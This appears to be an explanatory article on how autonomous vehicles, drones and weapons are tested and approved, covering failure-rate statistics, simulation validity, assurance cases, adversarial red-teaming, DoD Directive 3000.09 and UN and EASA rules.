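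*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part independent test for driverless cars. The car first faces set situations of varying difficulty, as in a human driving test. It then drives in simulated traffic based on recordings of real drivers, with dangerous manoeuvres such as sudden cut-ins made more frequent than in reality. Weighting the results to correct for the added danger gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the original simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than drivers in that original simulation, the estimate will be wrong for real roads, however many runs the testers add.

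Liu and colleagues keep the ordinary situations because, in research they cite, more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made up only of rare emergencies would leave out the conditions in which most of these crashes happened.

### When does a simulated run count?

A simulator can easily provide 2,995 clean runs, but they show only that the *simulated* drone fails less than 0.1% of the time. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence, while one that is harder produces false alarms, which waste engineers' time.

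A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving found that 76% tried to reduce the gap and 94% reported some measurement or validation. But only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing and perception, the driving software's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes. Studies therefore often show that a simulated camera image is more realistic without checking whether the simulated test gives the same pass-or-fail result as the real one.

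Checking a simulator by comparing its pass/fail verdicts with those from real flights takes many flights. Suppose the drone's engineers fly 59 scenarios both in simulation and outdoors, and never see a real failure that the simulator missed. By the zero-failure rule, this bounds such misses below 5% of runs. Bounding them below 0.1% would take 2,995 real flights, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. Comparing measured quantities, such as braking distance and position error, works better because each flight then provides many numbers instead of one verdict.

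CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report on US defence testing, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. This would avoid repeated work, though a mistake in a shared simulator would affect everyone's results.

When a team can run a large number of simulations, it also has to decide when to stop. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes stopping when recent runs add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate has a narrow margin of error, and few runs contain simulator artefacts. This is more sensible than stopping after a round number of runs, but it can't show whether the planner has no more faults or the simulator can't produce the situations that would expose them.

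### Counting earlier evidence

The zero-failure rule doesn't use what engineers knew about the drone before the first run, though they may have proved the monitor correct and measured the brakes. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally needs a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in that much detail.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs much less. The engineers state only how confident they are, $\theta$, that the failure rate is at or below a target $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than $p$ is at least

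$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the drone's target is at most one failure in 10,000 runs. If testers are 90% confident beforehand that the drone meets this target, 76 runs without a failure are enough to give them 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. If they are only 10% confident beforehand, they need 517 such runs to reach the same conclusion.

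Zhao and colleagues did the same for Kalra and Paddock's question. If engineers start out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If they start out 10% confident, they need 476 million.

An obvious objection is that someone has to supply the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the share of similar systems, with similar verification, that turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. A new kind of machine may have no such history. The method does limit the effect of an optimistic estimate, because no number of failure-free miles can support a claim better than the original target. It also requires many more miles after a failure. To support a claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the classical calculation requires 243 million miles,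 while the conservative one requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The drone's case for "stays inside the boundary" could include:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor intervenes in time if the position error and braking stay within their limits | Proof | A delay that the model leaves out |
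| The position error stays within its limit | Calibration flights in each permitted condition | Glare that the flights didn't include |
| The drone can brake at 5 m/s² | Measurements with a low battery and a tailwind | Worn motors |
| The drone notices when it leaves its envelope | Fault injection | A spoofed signal that it accepts as valid |
| The tested software is the software in use | Version records | An update |

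The proof splits a question about the whole drone into smaller ones that are easier to test. If the position error exceeds its limit on at most 1% of flights and the brakes fall short on at most 0.1%, the drone crosses the boundary on at most 1.1%, provided the other claims hold. The uncertainty also adds up, so if the engineers have 95% confidence in each figure, they are guaranteed only 90% confidence in the sum.

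The last column matters as much as the evidence, because an assurance case that leaves out the reasons a claim might be false can become a list of what went well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires engineers to deal explicitly with these reasons, which it calls *defeaters*.

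### Approval in steps

The owner can approve the envelope in parts. With *task-based certification*, which the Department of Defense's guidebook describes as gaining prominence, a system earns approval for particular tasks as its evidence grows, much as a trainee does. Testers break each task into smaller ones, measure performance in realistic scenarios, and withhold approval for tasks the system hasn't shown it can do. According to the guidebook, designing the scenarios and measures takes a lot of work, and judging complicated tasks can be subjective.

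The drone could start with photography in its two normal cells. Testers would also have to cover the nine cells that are a single change away, because the wind may rise or the satellite signal may fade during a flight, and the drone must at least land safely from each. That makes 11 cells and 3,289 runs, less than a third of the full programme. Later steps could allow the drone to keep working in poor light, then without satellite navigation.

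### Updates and field data

Engineers don't always have to restart the whole test count after a software update. If the photo-planning software is isolated and nothing else changes, the existing boundary evidence can remain valid, but after retraining the perception network, they have to measure the position error again.

For changes that affect safety, Zhao and colleagues calculate how far evidence from the old version supports the new one. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles to support the same claim. If they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement is higher because engineers started with 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but for the new version they have only the weaker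 belief that it is no worse than the old one.

New conditions raise the same question even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car moving from winter to summer driving, where adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. A thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Engineers could reuse even less evidence when moving from summer to winter, because they would have little reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse.

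Staged deployment limits what is at stake while evidence accumulates. The owner starts with a few drones and adds more as their safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next period.

The field data have to be detailed enough to distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers. In an invented log from Salako and Muhammad, a car's safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show four failures without their types. Salako and Muhammad found that even a deliberately cautious reading of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Interventions are also hard to judge afterwards. When the monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, somebody has to work out whether the car would have crashed without braking.

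### An adversary chooses the cell

Every failure rate so far is an average. If cell $c$ occurs on a share $w_c$ of flights and the drone fails there with probability $p_c$, the overall rate is $\sum_c w_c\,p_c$. An adversary who can create any of the conditions will pick the worst cell, so the failure rate against that adversary is $\max_c p_c$. Suppose all 36 cells are equally common, and the drone fails in 30% of runs in one cell and never in the others. The average is 0.8%, which meets a 1% limit, but the adversary succeeds in 30% of attempts.

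Changing the weights to match field data doesn't solve this, because an adversary who learns of a weakness can make the worst case as common as they like. They can also repeat a successful attack, so the failures are no longer independent.

Testing every cell to the 1% level removes the 30% cell, but a low failure rate within a cell can still hide specific conditions that always cause failure. Suppose the drone crosses its boundary only if jamming begins during one particular tenth of a second in a five-minute flight. With random start times, 299 runs would miss that moment about 90% of the time. The engineers could correctly claim that fewer than 1% of randomly timed attacks succeed, since the real figure is about 0.03%, but an adversary who finds the moment would succeed every time. To rule that out, they need a proof that covers every start time, or a monitor whose margin is large enough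 wherever the jamming begins.

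## What must be shown before a system is accepted?

The inspection drone's owner can decide alone that a 1% failure rate is good enough. For weapons, cars and aircraft, officials decide, following written rules on what evidence to ask for. In US defence the main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Many countries in Europe and Asia approve cars under UN regulations. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft.

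| | US weapons | Cars under UN rules | Machine learning in European aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Senior defence officials | A national approval authority | EASA |
| What the developer must show | The weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including enemy action | The car poses no unreasonable risk | The learned component meets its requirements throughout its operational design domain |
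| Formal proof | Absent from the directive; recommended in guidance | Not required | Permitted as one means of verification |
| Runtime monitoring | The weapon must stop or ask its operator if it can't keep within its limits | Required | Expected |
| Assurance case | Absent from the directive; recommended in guidance | Required in a draft regulation | Not required; developers document their process instead |

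None of these rules requires a formal proof.

### The testing clauses of Directive 3000.09

The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed machines, so it wouldn't apply to the inspection drone even if an army bought it.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. The under secretary for research must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Some weapons can skip this review, including supervised systems that intercept objects, rather than people, to defend a staffed base against sudden attacks.

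The directive requires testing for every weapon it covers, however the department buys it. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour as well as check expected behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes haven't weakened any critical safety feature.

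The clause on changes is the most specific. Testers must identify any new operating state (roughly what earlier sections called a mode), and the director of operational testing can order extra tests of it. If a change affects which states can follow which, testers may have to test the whole system again. This focus on states is justified, since seven of the eight real faults that Chambers and colleagues found in their search-and-rescue drones involved mode changes.

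The directive sets no failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. One programme could demand 299 clean runs and another 2,995, and both could claim to comply. Leaving the number out is reasonable, because a limit that suits a ship's missile defence in the open sea would be far too lax near a town. But someone still has to choose a number for each weapon before the tests begin. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

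Its definition of "failure" includes jamming, spoofing and decoys along with coding errors and malfunctions. A programme therefore can't leave a weapon's failure out of the results because an enemy caused it by spoofing. The drawback is that one category again covers both random faults and attacks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing section, so the duty to test remains, but a waiver removes the step where senior officials check that the testing was adequate. Outsiders can't tell how well the review works, because the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

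### Operational testing and withheld data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives more detailed rules for the last stage of testing, which takes place in realistic operational conditions. Its most useful rule calls for four sets of data. Developers train a model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both groups measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It has no examples in common with the other sets, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs.

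Keeping the fourth set hidden matters because developers who can see a test tend to adjust the model until it passes, even if they don't mean to cheat. But each time testers describe a failure and the developers retrain the model to fix it, the developers learn something about the set, so it gradually becomes less secret. Enlarging the set over time, as the manual suggests, helps.

The manual's requirements are less strict about adversaries. Tests of the model by itself "may include" its performance under attack, while tests of the complete system must include the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities. Testers must also consider whether compressing the model to fit the weapon's computer has changed its behaviour.

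The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A weapon whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning must still meet the directive's general testing clauses, but the manual gives its testers no procedure for doing so.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook covers the earlier, developmental stage. It matches 13 challenges, such as black-box components and missions that change over time, to recommended methods including formal verification, adversarial testing, runtime assurance and assurance cases. The department says the guidebook "is not a directive", so a programme can get approval without using any of these methods. The guidebook also excludes software that only advises people, because such software doesn't act physically. This leaves out programs that recommend targets to a human operator, which can contribute to the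 same mistakes as an autonomous weapon.

### Testing against adaptive adversaries

The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons "function as anticipated" against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This aim is sensible, but it isn't yet a specification, because the manufacturer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

The inspection drone's boundary is a simpler example than a weapon, and its testers would have to fill the same gaps:

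| Words in the directive | What testers must add | Invented example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| "Function as anticipated" | A specification | The drone never crosses the boundary, and lands needlessly on at most one flight in 20 |
| "Realistic operational environments" | Named cells of the envelope | The 16 cells in which the drone may keep working |
| "Realistic and practicable" | The adversary's equipment, access and budget | Two radio transmitters outside the fence, and no access to the drone itself |
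| "Adaptive" | What the adversary learns between attempts, and how many attempts are allowed | A red team sees the drone's track after every flight and has 100 flights |
| "Sufficient confidence" | A pass criterion, fixed in advance | No crossing in any of the 100 flights, for each of three separate teams |

The number of attempts makes a big difference. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of pushing the drone across its boundary, which is the failure rate that 299 clean runs are meant to rule out. An adversary who can try 100 times then succeeds at least once with probability

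$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To keep that probability below 5%, each attack may succeed at most 0.051% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 5,840 runs in which no attack succeeds. This figure assumes the adversary learns nothing between attempts. If the red team learns, its later flights are more informative than its earlier ones, and no simple formula converts a run of failed attacks into a failure rate for the system.

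Engineers can adapt too. The directive requires evidence that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, so a test could give them a fixed time, say three days, to repair a weakness before the red team attacks again. This would test whether they can keep up with the red team.

Which attacks are practicable also changes over time. An attack that needs a laboratory today may need only a cheap radio in two years. The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if the expected countermeasures now differ substantially from those in the original approval, but it doesn't clearly require one when the enemy changes and the weapon stays the same. The weapon's owners do have to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests, and that monitoring should cover the list of attacks in the original test plan.

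### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle.

It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning a new directive. This is weak evidence that the update has not been issued, since the article was about a new military command. The 2023 text remains the one to use until a newer one appears.

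Republicans, Democrats and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, have all called for clearer or newer rules. Senator Joni Ernst argued at a Senate hearing in May that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was never designed for (Military Times, *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, 2026). The administration had asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million. Michael agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, what adversaries can now do, and lessons from fighting Iran. He expected different levels of risk for different uses, and more frequent changes to the rules.

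Definitions of autonomous weapons are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. The wording matters for testing because it determines which weapons need the senior review.

The memorandum also argues more broadly for speed. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says that competitors kept deploying autonomous systems in the meantime. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced AI models available without delay. Many of those models are generative AI, which the operational test manual does not cover.

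The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, and it gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for national-security AI. These methods could supply some of the detail that the directive lacks, though the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". It also defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including *outside* the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this definition requires evidence from outside the operational envelope, where the inspection drone only has to land safely or stay on the ground.

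Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He worried that a hurried update could compress testing and weaken reviews, leading to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country restricts or withdraws US access to its bases. Test plans can easily miss this danger because most tests against an adversary check whether it can stop the weapon from working. A red team should also try to make the weapon hit the wrong target.

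AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, as saying troops must be "very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations.

The best argument for accepting systems quickly is that delay also endangers people. A base with no defence against drones remains exposed while it waits for approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order for counter-drone equipment that treats delay as a risk to weigh against that of using the equipment. Under the order, services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Approvers must also reuse relevant test results from other services and issue temporary approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

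Some of these measures are riskier than others. Dropping a duplicate review saves time and loses almost no evidence. Reusing test results is reasonable if someone has checked that the configuration, surroundings and likely attacks are the same. Temporary approval lowers the amount of evidence required, so it needs an end date and tight limits on use. Gallego's concern applies most when a deadline shortens the testing itself. A team can speed up a legal review by assigning more lawyers, but it has to wait for winter to test a drone in winter fog.

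### Congress and the operational test office

Congress could write testing requirements into law, which would make them harder to change than a directive. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said setting limits on the technology was part of Congress's job and should not be left to private companies.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would change who does the testing by authorising a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October 2026 only the Senate's version contained this provision. By early December its prospects had worsened, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Pentagon is going ahead with plans for a similar command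 and wants it partly operational by October 2027. In a memo that Vincent obtained, the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed no legislation.

A command that tests its own equipment could find faults sooner, because its testers would work alongside the people who use the equipment. But it would also have a reason to pass equipment it wants to field. This conflict of interest isn't new, since the armed services already have their own operational test agencies. The usual protection is a separate office that reports to the defense secretary. Under the directive, that office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes.

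In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. To carry out its duties under the 2023 directive, the office needs enough people to examine test plans closely. If the number of autonomous weapons grows on anything like the scale of the budget request, a smaller office will examine either fewer of them or each one less thoroughly.

### UN rules for automated driving

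UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else. A national authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the car tested. If it approves the car, other countries that apply the regulation accept that approval. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

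The regulation fixes part of the envelope. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The car has to detect its own failures and any weather that shortens its sensors' range, and respond, for example by slowing down or asking the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by coming to a stop.

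This arrangement needs a driver to ask, so it can't be used for a driverless taxi. A UN working party therefore drafted a wider regulation on automated driving systems and submitted it for a vote scheduled for June 2026. Under the draft, the manufacturer defines the operational design domain and must show that the vehicle detects when it is about to leave that domain and can reach a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer also presents a safety case, the car industry's name for an assurance case. The authority audits the company's safety management, checks the case against track and road tests, and receives reports of incidents after the vehicle goes on sale.

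A separate regulation, No. 155, covers cyberattacks, including counterfeit satellite-navigation messages. Separating the two lets security specialists judge the security evidence, but it can leave a gap between the safety and security audits. A safety auditor may accept that two sensors will seldom fail together by chance, while a security auditor examines attacks on each sensor separately. Both may therefore fail to check what the car does when someone jams its satellite receiver in fog.

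### Machine learning in aircraft

Under EASA's 2024 guidance, engineers build and test a system against its operational design domain, which also limits the system's use. Developers specify the range of each condition and how often its values are likely to occur, then show that their data cover the domain. They keep the final test data separate from the training data, much as the American manual requires. In operation, the system should monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain, and the safety assessment has to cover what happens when they aren't.

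The guidance covers software that assists a person or works in a team with one. It leaves more advanced automation for later, so it probably would not cover the inspection drone, which nobody supervises continuously. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal to turn its approach into formal specifications and asked for comments.

Engineers also need an agreed method for producing the evidence. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard, still a draft in late 2025, applies to models that learn from labelled examples before the flight and then stay fixed. It defines an operational design domain for each learned component and traces that domain to the conditions in which the whole aircraft flies.

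The European guidance, the draft standard and the American manual all leave out reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to use a reinforcement-learning controller in an aircraft can instead put a trusted monitor around it, under the ASTM F3269 standard.
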